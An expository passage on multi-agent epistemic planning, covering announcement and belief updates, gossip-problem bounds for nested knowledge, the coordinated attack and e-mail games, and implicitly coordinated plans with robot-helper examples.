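Suppose someone truthfully announces that Bob does not know Anne's number. This is false only at (1,0), so the update removes that world and keeps the other four. Both agents already knew that the announcement was true, and Anne still thinks Bob has 2 or 4, while Bob still thinks Anne has 3 or 5. But the announcement changes what they know about each other's knowledge. Before it, Anne did not know that Bob knew that she knew he did not have 0. Now Bob does not have 0 in any remaining world, so it is common knowledge that he does not have it.

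In the earlier example with five worlds, Anne now truthfully says, "I do not know your number." This is false only at (5,4), so that world disappears. It was the only world that Bob could not tell from the actual one, so he now knows that Anne has 3. He also knows that she does not know his number. But Anne cannot tell that he has learned hers, because for all she knows he has 2, in which case he would still not know whether she has 1 or 3. If he then told her that he knew her number, she could conclude that he has 4.

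The announcement about Bob changes the effect of Anne's sentence, even though it looked useless. If it comes first, it removes (1,0) before Anne speaks. Her sentence is then false at (1,2) as well as at (5,4), because if she had 1 she would know that Bob has 2. The update removes both worlds and leaves (3,4) and (3,2), which Anne cannot tell apart. Bob knows her number at both, so she now knows that he has learned it.

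With these two announcements available, Anne's sentence is enough for Bob to know her number, but both announcements are needed for Anne to know that he knows it. The announcement that Bob doesn't know her number must come first, because it is false once Anne has spoken. A planner that valued announcements only by whether someone learns a number from them would discard this first step and miss the only plan that achieves the second goal.

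### What an action gives away

Anne spoke only about her own ignorance, but Bob learned her number from what she said. A planner that has to keep her number secret must therefore treat an admission of ignorance as a possible leak.

Actions other than speech can leak information in the same way. Suppose Bob types in the first code in front of Anne and the door opens. This event has the precondition s, because the door opens only if the code is correct. Anne sees which event occurs, so the update removes every world where s is false, and she learns the code. If she sees the door open but cannot see which code Bob typed, the event model needs a second event for the other code and a link for Anne between the two events. She then learns only that Bob knows the code.

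With speech, the planner also has to consider what the speaker must know to say something sincerely. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann and Bob each hold a red or white card and see only their own. Both cards are red. Ann says, "We do not both have white cards." If the precondition is only that the sentence is true, the update removes just the world with two white cards, and Bob still does not know Ann's color. But Ann has not seen Bob's card, so she can know that her sentence is true only if her own card is red. With the precondition "Ann knows that they do not both have white cards", the update also removes the world where her card is white and his is red, and Bob learns that hers is red. A planner that used the weaker precondition would conclude that Ann's card was still secret. In the number puzzle, the choice of precondition makes no difference, because in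 S5 someone who does not know a number knows that they don't.

A question can also give information to the person being asked. The encyclopedia gives the example of a conference chair who cannot remember whether an author's paper was accepted. His secretary has just phoned every author whose paper was rejected. When the author asks him whether he knows the result, the chair can work out that the paper was accepted, since otherwise the author would already know. Bolander's model of a phone call asking for information would miss this inference. It has one event for each answer ("yes", "no" and "I don't know") but no condition on what the caller knows, so the person who answers learns nothing from the question. To capture the inference, the model would need a precondition that the caller does not know the answer.

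### When a false belief meets the truth

After Bob reads the slip without Anne suspecting anything, her arrows lead only to (w1, n) and (w2, n), where he does not know the code. Suppose he then truthfully tells her, "I know which code is correct." This public announcement removes both of those worlds. The actual world remains, but Anne has no arrows left.

Without arrows, the condition for belief holds trivially for every statement, so Anne now believes s, ¬s and everything else. If a planner's goal is for Anne to believe that the first code is correct, it can achieve this by letting Bob read the slip in secret and then having him say that he knows the code, even though he never tells her what it is. Every goal that requires her not to believe something also becomes unreachable.

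The problem arises because the update never restores a possibility that an agent had excluded, which is also why knowledge lasts. If Anne was only unsure whether Bob had looked, the same announcement causes no problem. It removes the same two worlds, but her link between (w1, r1) and (w2, r2) remains, so she learns that Bob knows the code and still does not know it herself.

One repair, which Baltag and colleagues attribute to Steiner, lets an agent reject any information that contradicts her beliefs. Anne's beliefs then remain consistent, but she remains wrong, so a plan can never correct her.

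Another repair is to use a plausibility model, in which an agent keeps every world she cannot strictly exclude and ranks them by how plausible she finds them. She knows what is true in all of them and believes what is true in the most plausible ones. If Anne suspects nothing, she keeps all four worlds but ranks (w1, n) and (w2, n) above (w1, r1) and (w2, r2). If Bob then says he knows the code and can prove it, she eliminates the top two worlds and falls back on the other two. She now knows that he has the code but still does not know what it is, which is how a person would respond.

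If Bob offers no proof, his statement removes no worlds but makes those where he knows the code more plausible to Anne than the rest. Anne then believes him but could change her mind again. Baltag and colleagues also use this method to model lies. If Bob falsely says he knows that the second code is correct and Anne trusts him, (w2, r2) becomes her most plausible world. Proof that he knows the first code is correct would still correct her belief.

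These results come from the action-priority update, a rule that Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets developed. It forms the same pairs of worlds and events as the product update. Among pairs whose worlds Anne could not tell apart, (w, e) ranks above (v, f) if she finds event e more plausible than f. If she finds the events equally plausible, the pairs keep the order of w and v. New information thus takes priority over old beliefs. The drawback is that whoever writes the planning task must rank the worlds and events for every agent.

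Planners normally have no such rankings, and Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, study how beliefs can be revised without them. In their view, there is still no established theory of how to update an ordinary epistemic state when an agent discovers that a belief was false. They start from the AGM postulates, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985 as requirements on how a single reasoner revises its beliefs. Their multi-agent version covers the case where an agent a comes to believe a plain fact φ. Afterwards a must believe φ, and a's beliefs must be consistent if φ is consistent. Every other agent whose beliefs were consistent must still have consistent beliefs. If φ was compatible with what a already believed, a's new beliefs about facts must be exactly what follows from the old ones together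 with φ.

Thielscher and Son show that these requirements can be met, but the simplest method that meets them discards the whole state when φ contradicts what a believes. It then starts again from a state in which it is common knowledge that nobody believes anything substantial, and adds a's belief in φ. If Anne and Bob both believe that the first code is correct and Anne alone learns that it is wrong, Bob loses his belief about the code too, although he has heard nothing.

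A gentler method uses an event model. If agent a considers φ possible, the model removes a's arrows to worlds where φ is false, as in the ordinary update. If a is sure that φ is false, the model makes φ true in the worlds that a considers possible, changing as little else there as possible. The other agents notice nothing and keep their beliefs about facts. This method meets the AGM requirements for a single revision, but only some of the further requirements for repeated revisions, such as the rule that a belief should have no effect once a later one has contradicted it.

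A variant always changes the facts and never removes arrows. Thielscher and Son state that it satisfies all their requirements if the underlying method for revising plain facts does, but an example seems to count against this. Suppose Anne believes that either the first code is correct and the alarm is on, or the second code is correct and the alarm is off. If she learns that the first code is correct, she should conclude that the alarm is on. The variant turns her second possibility into one where the first code is correct and the alarm is off, so she cannot tell whether the alarm is on. That would be reasonable if someone had just changed the lock, but Anne has only learned how it was already set.

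A more serious gap for nested goals is that these methods revise only beliefs about plain facts, whereas Anne's mistake was about what Bob knows. Changing the facts in her worlds would not help, because (w1, n) and (w1, r1) agree on every fact about the door and differ only in what Bob knows. Thielscher and Son leave to future work both the requirements for such higher-order beliefs and a detailed comparison with plausibility models. For now, plausibility models are the better choice when a plan has to correct someone's mistake about another person's knowledge.

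A planner without rankings can still detect the breakdown by checking, after each update, that every agent has an arrow from every world reachable from the actual one. If the check fails, the planner can discard the plan. This check is safe but strict, because it excludes any plan that first deceives someone and later reveals the truth. For example, the father could plan to wrap the present in secret but not to give it to his daughter afterwards.

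## What each added level of knowledge costs in messages

A public announcement can create every level of knowledge at once, because everyone hears it and knows that the others do. If agents can talk only in pairs, each further level takes more conversations. The gossip problem, a puzzle from the early 1970s, gives a way to count them. Each of n agents starts with a secret that nobody else knows. When two of them talk on the phone, they tell each other everything they know. The problem is to find the fewest calls needed for everyone to know every secret.

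For n agents to all learn each other's secrets, where n is at least four, the minimum is 2n − 4 calls, or 16 calls for ten people. *Simple epistemic planning* (Cooper, Herzig and colleagues, 2016) extended the problem to nested knowledge. At depth 1 the goal is that everyone knows all the secrets, at depth 2 that everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In one of the paper's examples, each secret is one partner's agreement to a joint contract. A partner may refuse to spend money until they know that all the others know that everyone has agreed, which is a goal of depth 2.

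In this version, callers share the secrets they know and what they know about other people's knowledge. The secrets never change and the goals contain no negation, so a call cannot undo what earlier calls achieved.

### Six calls for four people

Four people, Anne, Bob, Carol and Dave, can reach depth 2 in six calls.

| Call | Callers | What both callers know afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anne and Carol | Anne's and Carol's secrets |
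| 2 | Bob and Dave | Bob's and Dave's secrets |
| 3 | Anne and Dave | all four secrets, and that Anne and Dave both know them |
| 4 | Bob and Carol | all four secrets, and that Bob and Carol both know them |
| 5 | Anne and Carol | that all four people know all four secrets |
| 6 | Bob and Dave | that all four people know all four secrets |

After call 4 everyone knows every secret, but nobody knows that everyone does. Anne, for example, cannot tell whether Bob and Carol have talked yet. In call 5 Anne tells Carol that she and Dave know every secret, and Carol tells her the same about herself and Bob. Bob and Dave exchange the same information in call 6. Repeating calls 3 and 4 would then achieve depth 3. Anne could tell Dave that she and Carol know that everyone knows the secrets, and Dave could tell her the same about himself and Bob.

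In larger groups, two people act as hubs, as Anne and Bob do in the table, and the others form two teams. In the first pass, one hub calls each member of the first team and the other hub calls each member of the second. In the next pass, the hubs swap teams and work through them in reverse order. Each hub therefore starts with the person the other hub called last, who has heard everything the other hub collected. A pass takes n − 2 calls. In the first pass the hubs only gather secrets, but every later pass adds a level, because the hubs spread what they gathered in the previous pass and learn who has now heard it. Depth d therefore takes d + 1 passes, or (d + 1)(n − 2) calls.

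This schedule requires two people who can each call everyone else, and it takes 24 calls for ten people at depth 2. If the phone lines form a single chain through all ten people, or if every call must involve one central person, 25 calls are enough. Any network that connects everyone, directly or through others, needs at most d(2n − 3) calls for n people at depth d, which is 34 in this case.

The table below gives the smallest possible numbers for ten people, including versions with one-way messages and with simultaneous calls.

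| Depth | Two-way calls | One-way messages | Steps with simultaneous calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 18 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 | 27 | 7 |
| 3 | 32 | 36 | 10 |

These figures don't measure how long the calls last. Each added level multiplies the number of possible statements by the number of agents, so for ten people there are 1,000 statements of the form "i knows that j knows k's secret" and 10,000 at the next level. The schedule above stays practical because callers can summarise, as Anne does when she says that she and Dave know everything.

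Formulas like these also save a planner a lot of searching. In *Solving Gossip Problems using Answer Set Programming*, Erdem and Herzig (2020) used a general-purpose logic solver to search for the best schedule with simultaneous calls. The search took more than five minutes for seven people at depth 1.

### Why no schedule does better

The proof that (d + 1)(n − 2) calls are necessary is by induction on the depth d. The base case is the classic result that depth 1 needs at least 2(n − 2) calls when there are four or more agents. The inductive hypothesis is that depth k needs at least (k + 1)(n − 2) calls.

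1. Some call makes the last missing fact of depth k true. Say this fact is "Bob knows f". By assumption, at least (k + 1)(n − 2) calls have taken place by the end of that call.
2. Before the call, nobody could know that Bob knew f, because he didn't. After it, only Bob and the person he talked to know.
3. At depth k + 1, the other n − 2 people must also know that Bob knows f.
4. A later call can give this fact to at most one new person, because one of the two callers must already have it. The next level therefore takes at least n − 2 more calls, which makes (k + 2)(n − 2) in total.

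In the four-person schedule, Bob learns Anne's secret in call 4, and at that point only he and Carol know that he has learned it. Anne finds out in call 5 and Dave in call 6.

The published proofs by Cooper and colleagues, and by Herzig and Maffre in *How to share knowledge by gossiping*, track the news that the whole goal of depth k has been met. They assume that the two people whose call completes the goal know this news. The assumption fails in the four-person schedule, where Bob and Carol make the call that completes depth 1 but neither knows that Anne and Dave have talked. Anne and Carol then both learn at once, in call 5, that everyone knows everything. Tracking a single fact instead avoids the mistake and gives the same bound.

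The formula does not cover groups of two or three. Two people need only one call for any depth, since each knows that the other has heard everything. Herzig and Maffre show that three people need d + 2 calls for depth d. In *A Simple Account of Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, Cooper, Herzig and colleagues checked small cases by computer and confirmed that five people need nine calls at depth 2, which matches the formula.

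### Letters instead of calls

With letters or emails, only the recipient learns anything, and the sender does not find out whether the message has arrived. Replacing each call with two letters would take 48 letters for ten people at depth 2, but 27 are enough. The ten people form a line and each writes to the next, so the last person learns all the secrets. On the way back, each letter contains all the secrets and a list of those who already know them, so the first person learns that everyone knows them. Each further pass along the line adds a level.

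Each pass takes n − 1 letters, and reaching depth d takes d + 1 passes, for a total of (d + 1)(n − 1) letters. No schedule can use fewer. When a letter makes the last missing fact of a level true, only its recipient knows that fact, so the other n − 1 people each need another letter. The total is only d + 1 more than with two-way calls, for any group size.

### Why seven people need more time than eight

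If several pairs can talk at the same time, the number of steps may matter more than the number of calls. Each person can take part in one call per step, so a secret can reach at most two people after one step, four after two and eight after three. Ten people therefore need four steps at depth 1. For an even number of people n, depth 1 takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Each further level adds ⌈log₂ n⌉ − 1 steps, because two people know the last missing fact of a level as soon as it becomes true. Reaching depth d therefore takes d(⌈log₂ n⌉ − 1) + 1 steps in total.

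Cooper and colleagues give a schedule that achieves this if the group can be split into equal halves, with a phone line from each person to everyone in the other half. The schedule saves time but uses more calls. Ten people reach depth 2 in 7 steps, but they make five calls in each step, for a total of 35 instead of 24.

At depth 1, seven people need more steps than eight. Eight people need three steps, with everyone on the phone in each one. In a group of seven, one person has to sit out the first step. After that step only this person knows their secret, and after two more steps at most four people know it, so a fourth step is necessary. An eighth person adds a secret to spread but also gives the idle person someone to talk to.

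Each further level takes at least two more steps in either group, since the number of people who know a new fact can grow only from two to four and then to eight. Eight people therefore need 2d + 1 steps, and seven need at least 2d + 2. Cooper and colleagues give a schedule of 3d + 1 steps for seven people and state that this is the minimum, but their general formula for odd numbers cannot be right, because it gives a minimum of five steps for three people at depth 2, and Herzig and Maffre need only four calls. Seven people at depth 2 therefore need either six or seven steps.

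### Messages in the right order

The order of the calls matters as well as their number. For Anne to know that Bob knows Carol's secret, the secret must first travel from Carol to Bob, and news of this must then travel from Bob to Anne. If Bob talks to Anne before he talks to Carol, Anne learns nothing about Carol's secret from these two calls. The required order is the order of the names in the formula, read from the inside out. A schedule for ten people at depth 2 must contain such a chain for each of the 720 ordered choices of three people. 24 calls can be enough because each call belongs to many chains.

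In *How processes learn*, Chandy and Misra (1985) proved a general version of this rule for any system in which agents communicate only by messages and have no common clock or limit on delivery times. Suppose Bob does not know b at one moment, and at a later moment Anne knows that Carol knows that Bob knows b. Between these two moments, a chain of messages must have run from Bob to Carol and then to Anne, possibly through other agents.

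The proof treats whole histories of the system as possible worlds. Anne cannot tell two histories apart if she has done, sent and received the same things in both. Suppose the goal is for Anne to know that Bob knows b, but Bob did not know b at some earlier moment and no chain of messages has run from him to Anne since. Then some history looks the same to Anne as the actual one but leaves Bob as he was at that moment. Anne cannot rule this history out, so she does not know that Bob knows b. For a deeper goal, the proof links histories that an agent cannot tell apart, using one link for each name in the formula. If the chain of messages is missing, these links lead back to the earlier moment.

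A planner can use this rule to test a goal before searching for a plan. If no route through the phone network visits the agents in the required order, the goal cannot be achieved. In the gossip problem, passing the test is also sufficient, so every goal without a "not" is achievable in a connected network.

A similar rule covers knowledge of facts that can change. Chandy and Misra describe five agents in a row, p, q, r, s and t, who pass a single token back and forth. While r has the token, r knows that q knows that p does not have it, because the token can reach p only through q. This remains true until r passes the token to q. In general, if Anne knows that Bob knows something, Bob cannot lose that knowledge until a message travels from Anne to Bob, directly or through others.

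Chandy and Misra also used the rule to find out how many messages some practical tasks need. For example, detecting that a distributed computation has finished may take at least as many extra messages as the computation itself used. Detecting that an agent has failed is impossible without time limits, because its silence could also mean that it is slow.

### What clocks change

When agents have clocks and know the limits on delivery times, they can learn something without receiving a message about it. Suppose Carol posts the same notice to Anne and Bob at nine in the morning. The notice states when and to whom she sent it, and everyone knows that letters arrive within a day. At nine the next morning, Anne knows that Bob has received the notice, although he has sent her no message. Without the limit on delivery, she would have to hear from him, directly or through someone else.

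Ben-Zvi and Moses, in *Beyond Lamport's happened-before*, study how agents in such systems can carry out a series of actions in a fixed order. This requires a pattern of communication they call a centipede. Its body is a chain of messages, and each leg is a delivery that the time limits guarantee. In the example, the body runs from Carol to Anne, and a leg runs from Carol to Bob. *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination* extends the idea to knowledge at different times, such as Anne knowing at noon that Bob will know something by three. The legs can then end at different times.

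Herzig and Maffre point out that in the gossip problem, the 2(n − 2) calls for depth 1 are enough for every depth if everyone has the same clock and knows the schedule. If the four people in the first table make one call per minute, they all know after four minutes that calls 1 to 4 have taken place, and so that everyone knows every secret. With a shared clock, ten people need only 16 calls for depth 2 or 3, instead of 24 or 32. The lower-bound proof doesn't apply because people can learn from the clock that Bob knows f.

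However, this saving depends on every call happening on time. If call 4 fails and only Bob and Carol notice, Anne and Dave will wrongly believe that everyone knows everything. The other counts also depend on nobody passing on a secret incorrectly. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (2026) examines which goals about knowledge agents can still achieve with a simple calling rule when at most one transmission can contain an error. Agents can sometimes work out the correct version of someone's secret without calling that person.

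### When calls carry only secrets

The low counts without a clock depend on callers saying what they know about other people's knowledge. *Everyone knows that everyone knows* (van Ditmarsch, Gattinger and Ramezanian, 2020) considers calls in which people exchange only secrets. Four people can still reach depth 2, but the paper's example takes eight calls instead of six. Anne cannot tell Carol that Dave knows everything, so Carol has to talk to Dave herself.

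van Ditmarsch and Gattinger (2024), in *You can only be lucky once*, proved that without a clock the minimum for n ≥ 4 is n − 2 + n(n − 1)/2 calls. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs needs a call after which both callers know every secret, and the first n − 2 calls of any schedule come too early for this. For ten people the minimum is 53 calls, compared with 24 if callers can report on each other's knowledge. If only one person has to know that everyone knows every secret, 17 calls are enough.

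The hard part of the proof is handling what van Ditmarsch and Gattinger call lucky calls, in which someone learns that a third person knows everything. Suppose Anne calls Carol, then Dave, then Carol again. Anne, Carol and Dave now know all three of their secrets but not Bob's. Bob then calls Carol, and Anne calls Carol again and hears Bob's secret. Anne can conclude that Bob knows everything, because whoever he talked to first already had the other three secrets. But each person can be lucky only once, and a lucky call doesn't reduce the total number of calls, because Bob still has to talk to Anne to learn that she knows everything.

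Depth 3 is impossible in this setting, however many calls people make. Suppose Anne finally learns, in a call with Bob, that everyone knows every secret. She cannot rule out that Bob is still unsure whether someone else, such as Carol, knows them all. Later calls cannot settle this, because everyone already has all the secrets and the calls contain nothing new. If calls can include reports about knowledge, ten people can reach depth 3 in 32 calls.

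A clock helps in this setting too. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues studied a rule that lets each pair talk only once. If everyone knows the rule and notices every call, even between other people, every possible order of calls leads to depth 2. Ten people then need at most 45 calls.

Unanswered calls can also carry information. Suppose that anyone who knows that everyone knows every secret stops answering the phone, and that this rule is common knowledge. In the four-person example, Anne is the first to know this, after six calls. Bob, Carol and Dave then each ring her, get no answer, and learn that everyone knows every secret. They could not have learned this from an ordinary call to Anne, because she could only have repeated secrets they already knew. This version takes nine calls instead of eight, but van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that unanswered calls can shorten the schedule in other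 cases. If each pair may call only once, however, some orders of calls never reach the goal under this rule.

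## How many levels coordination needs

The contract partners in the gossip problem needed only depth 2, and they could rely on their calls getting through. If messages can get lost and people have to act at the same moment, no finite depth makes coordination certain. But in many joint tasks people can act in turn, and then one or two levels are often enough.

### Two generals and a messenger

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses an old puzzle, the coordinated attack problem, to show what simultaneous action requires. Two army divisions hold hills on either side of a valley where the enemy waits. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses, so neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They have no plan yet, and they can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

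Suppose General A sends the message "attack at dawn" and General B receives it. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it, so A will not attack. B sends a confirmation. When it arrives, A knows that B knows the plan, but B does not know whether the confirmation arrived, and he knows that A will not attack without it. A could confirm the confirmation, but then A would not know whether that message arrived. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge but leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived.

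The proof that no number of messages is enough has four premises:

1. If no message arrives, neither general attacks.
2. Whenever one general attacks, so does the other.
3. What a general does depends only on what he has sent and received and on the time.
4. Any message may fail to arrive, and without a reply its sender cannot tell whether it did.

Suppose the generals attack after some number of delivered messages. The sender of the last message would have seen the same things if the enemy had captured the messenger. By premise 3 he would attack in that case too, and by premise 2 so would the other general, so the last message was unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to the message before it, and so on until no messages are left, which contradicts premise 1. So under any protocol that meets all the requirements, nobody ever attacks.

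Halpern and Moses also explain the result in terms of knowledge. If A attacks, he also attacks in every history that he cannot tell from the actual one, and B attacks there too, so A knows that both are attacking. The same holds for B. Every link from a history with an attack therefore leads to another history with an attack, however long the chain, so the attack must be common knowledge. But it cannot be, because messages can be lost. If 17 messages have arrived, the sender of the last cannot rule out that only 16 did. With 16, the other general could not rule out 15, and so on down to the history with no messages, where nobody attacks.

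Other tasks need a large but finite depth. Suppose k children in a group have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. The k muddy children all say yes the kth time he asks. To do this, they need knowledge of depth k that someone is muddy, and before their father spoke they had only depth k − 1. If Anne and Bob are the two muddy children, both could already see that someone was muddy. But Anne thought she might be clean, in which case Bob would have seen no mud, so she did not know that he knew. After the announcement, she learns from Bob's first "no" that he can see mud, which must be on her.

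### Accepting some risk or delay

Halpern and Moses show that even if the generals may attack at different times, no protocol can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will. The generals can still make it very likely that both attack. Suppose each messenger has an independent even chance of getting through. A sends ten with the same order to attack at dawn, and attacks then whatever happens. B attacks if at least one arrives. With this plan, A attacks alone about once in a thousand times. It requires only that B know the order and that A think it very likely that B knows it.

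Reliable delivery isn't enough for common knowledge either if the delivery time is uncertain. Suppose Anne sends Bob an undated message that arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and both know this. One second after sending it, Anne knows that Bob has it. Bob can't tell whether it arrived at once, so he can't be sure that she knows this until a second after he receives it. He may have received it a second late, so Anne has to wait two seconds after sending it before she knows that he knows that she knows he has it. Each further level of knowledge takes another second, so the message never becomes common knowledge. If the message states when she sent it and they share an exact clock, it becomes common knowledge one second after she sends it.

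Strictly speaking, the father's announcement has the same defect, because the children may take it in at slightly different moments. Halpern and Moses point out that people can still coordinate because few tasks need perfect simultaneity, and they define weaker states of knowledge for tasks that don't. For example, if a broadcast reaches all listeners within the same second, they can coordinate actions that only have to happen within a second of each other.

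### Rubinstein's e-mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that generals who accept some risk may still not attack, however many messages they have exchanged. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) uses a slightly simpler version of the game, in which the enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong.

| | Weak enemy | Strong enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1 each | −2 each |
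| One attacks | −2 for the attacker, 0 for the other | −2 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 0 each | 0 each |

Only general A learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is, his computer automatically e-mails general B's, which replies, and so on until an e-mail gets lost. Suppose this happens to one e-mail in ten. When the exchange stops, each general sees how many e-mails his own computer has sent and decides what to do.

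1. If A's computer has sent none, the enemy is strong, so A does not attack.
2. If B's computer has sent none, B has received nothing. The probability is 10/11 that the enemy is strong and 1/11 that A's first e-mail got lost. Even if A were sure to attack in the second case, B could expect only −2 × 10/11 + 1 × 1/11 = −19/11 from attacking. He does better by staying put, which gives him 0.
3. If A's computer has sent one, either that e-mail got lost (10/19) or the reply did (9/19). In the first case B does not attack, by step 2. A can therefore expect at most −2 × 10/19 + 1 × 9/19 = −11/19, so he stays put.
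4. If B's computer has sent one, the same sum applies to him, because by step 3 A does not attack if he has sent only one.

The same argument applies however many e-mails the generals exchange. A general who gets no reply always thinks it slightly more likely that his last e-mail got lost than that the reply did, because a reply is sent only if his e-mail arrived. After 17 e-mails he knows that the enemy is weak, knows that the other general knows it, and so on for many levels, but he acts as if he knew none of this. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) found that the result also holds with more realistic timing and in larger groups whose members never all meet at once.

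Whether the generals can coordinate depends on the payoffs. If a general lost only half a point by attacking alone or attacking a strong enemy, A's expected payoff from attacking after one e-mail would be 9/19 − 5/19 = 4/19, provided that B attacks whenever he has received one. Step 3 would then fail, and the generals could coordinate.

The automatic replies also make coordination harder. Suppose the payoffs are the original ones, but A's computer sends a single e-mail that B's cannot answer. The e-mail arrives nine times in ten, so if B attacks whenever he receives it, A can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 from attacking. With automatic replies, receiving no reply raises the probability that A's e-mail got lost from 10% to more than half. A planner that values depth for its own sake would add the replies anyway and prevent the players from coordinating. *Coordination in an email game without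 "almost common knowledge"* describes a similar solution, in which a mediator informs both players in the same way. If messages rarely fail, the players can then coordinate without a long series of levels.

### Doubts about perfect reasoners

The strict results also assume a lot about the generals. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, imagines them explaining to their queen that seventeen messages were too few. He thinks it can obviously make sense to attack after a few messages, even though the messages never create common belief in the attack, so he rejects the claim that rational generals need this common belief to attack.

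The proof of that claim requires that both generals be rational, meaning that each attacks only if he believes the other will, and that they have common belief that both are rational. Lederman shows that if this common belief holds only to some finite depth, however large, rational generals can attack without common belief that they will.

In the e-mail game, suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is a hothead who attacks after sending one e-mail, against his own interest. If A is not a hothead, he attacks after sending two. When B has sent one e-mail, A has sent either one (with probability 10/19) or two (9/19), so A attacks with probability 0.6 × 10/19 + 9/19 = 15/19. B's expected payoff from attacking is 15/19 − 2 × 4/19 = 7/19, so it is rational for him to attack. The same doubts can make it rational for an A who is not a hothead to attack once he has sent two e-mails.

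The doubt in this example has to be substantial, since B would stay put if he thought the chance of a hothead was below about 37%. But in longer chains, both generals can be rational, be sure that the other is rational, and be sure that the other is sure of it, as long as there is doubt at some deeper level. Lederman's argument shows that coordination can be rational without common knowledge, but a planner cannot use it to predict when people will actually coordinate.

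Strzalecki instead limits how far players can reason. A level-0 player may do anything, and a level-k player chooses the best reply to players at lower levels. Suppose level-0 players always attack. B at level 1 then attacks once he has received an e-mail. A at level 2, who expects to face this B, does not attack after sending only one e-mail, because it probably got lost, but he attacks after sending two. If everyone expects an opponent exactly one level below, the number of e-mails needed keeps growing with the level. But Strzalecki proves that, under a fairly general assumption about players' beliefs, the same finite number of e-mails is enough for players of every level to coordinate.

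He cites an experiment by the economist Colin Camerer in which people did coordinate after a certain number of messages. But when they repeated the game, they needed more and more messages, until coordination became impossible. Limited reasoning may therefore be a better explanation of people's first attempts at such a game than of their play once they have experience.

### Plans in which each agent sees that its part will work

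Most joint plans do not require two people to act at the same instant. Suppose Anne is going on holiday and wants to lend Bob her apartment. She could put the key under the doormat, and Bob could take it and open the door. An outside observer who knows where the key is can see that this plan works, but Bob does not know the key is there, so Anne cannot count on him to look for it. If she also phones to tell him, he can work out the rest himself.

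Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*, call the second version an implicitly coordinated plan. The agents never agree on a plan. Instead, whoever takes each step must know, when the time comes, that the step is possible and that the rest of the plan will then succeed. Write ((a))φ for "action a is possible and is certain to lead to φ", and h for "Bob has the key". Once the key is under the mat, Anne's plan to phone Bob and let him take it must satisfy

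K_Anne((phone)) K_Bob((take)) h

Before the call, Bob cannot distinguish between two worlds, one with the key under the mat and one without. If he reaches under the mat, he gets the key only in the first. As far as he knows, the action may fail, so K_Bob((take))h is false, although the action would in fact succeed. The call removes the second world. Bob then knows that taking the key will work, and Anne knows this in advance.

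The formula has depth 2. Each handover to a different agent puts another K in front of the rest of the plan, while several steps in a row by the same agent need only one K. Unlike the generals, Bob does not need to know that Anne knows he has the message, because he loses nothing by looking under the mat even if she doesn't know this. If Anne sends a text that may get lost, one confirmation from Bob is enough to reassure her, and he does not need to know that the confirmation arrived.

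A plan can also rely on knowledge that an agent will gain only later. In another example from Engesser and colleagues, agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 but can hand it only to agent 2. Only someone who receives the letter can see the name on the envelope. At first agent 2 does not know whether the letter is for him or for agent 3, so he cannot be sure that passing it on will be right. Agent 1 can still plan both handovers, because agent 2 will read the name when he gets the letter. Agent 2 could also plan ahead with a policy, which is a plan that prescribes an action for each thing he may learn.

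Engesser and colleagues tested their planner on random networks of agents who pass letters to their neighbours, running 100 trials for each setting. When each recipient could read the addressee's name, the planner took an average of 0.02 seconds for 10 agents and 5 seconds for 50. The direct route for 50 agents averaged 3.6 handovers. In a harder version, recipients could check only whether the letter was for them, so in the worst case it had to visit everyone. The average time rose from 0.02 seconds for 10 agents to 39 seconds for 30. Planning time grew mainly with the length of the plan. Keeping track of the agents' knowledge added little time, because a state never had more worlds than there were agents.

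Unlike agreed plans, these plans leave open who acts first, so agents may choose incompatible plans and have to plan again. Anne could set out to bring Bob the key while he sets out to fetch it, and each could find the other's home empty and turn back. Engesser and colleagues acknowledge that such replanning can go on forever.

### Uncertain beliefs and robot helpers

Anne's phone call works because she can be certain that Bob has heard her. An agent that has only probabilities for what others believe can plan with an interactive POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). In an ordinary POMDP, an agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses the action with the best expected result. In an interactive POMDP, the agent also assigns probabilities to models of the other agents, including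 their beliefs and goals. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on up to a fixed limit.

Suppose Anne has texted Bob, texts arrive nine times in ten, and he will not come unless he has read hers. A phone call would take her 1 unit of effort, and a wasted holiday for Bob would be as bad as 20 units. Without the call, the expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, so she should phone. If the call took 3 units, she should rely on the text. A planner that accepts only guaranteed plans would reject the text in both cases. Anne needs only a level-1 model here, which corresponds to depth 2, because she has beliefs about Bob's belief. As in Strzalecki's theory, the choice of level-0 behaviour can affect the results at every higher level.

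Robots that help people face both kinds of problem. *Epistemic Planning* (Baral, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) reports on a seminar whose participants listed robots for disabled or elderly people among the field's long-term applications. They called these tasks "almost cooperative" because what is good for the person is generally good for the helper, with exceptions when the person is not fully rational, such as a patient with Alzheimer's disease.

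If a robot moves a person's glasses to a shelf and its plan relies on the person to fetch them, implicit coordination requires the robot to tell the person where the glasses are. Telling a forgetful person once may not be enough. Agents never forget under the product update, so a robot using this update would keep treating the person as informed. The robot would need to model forgetting or repeat the information just before the person needs it.

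### How many levels people follow

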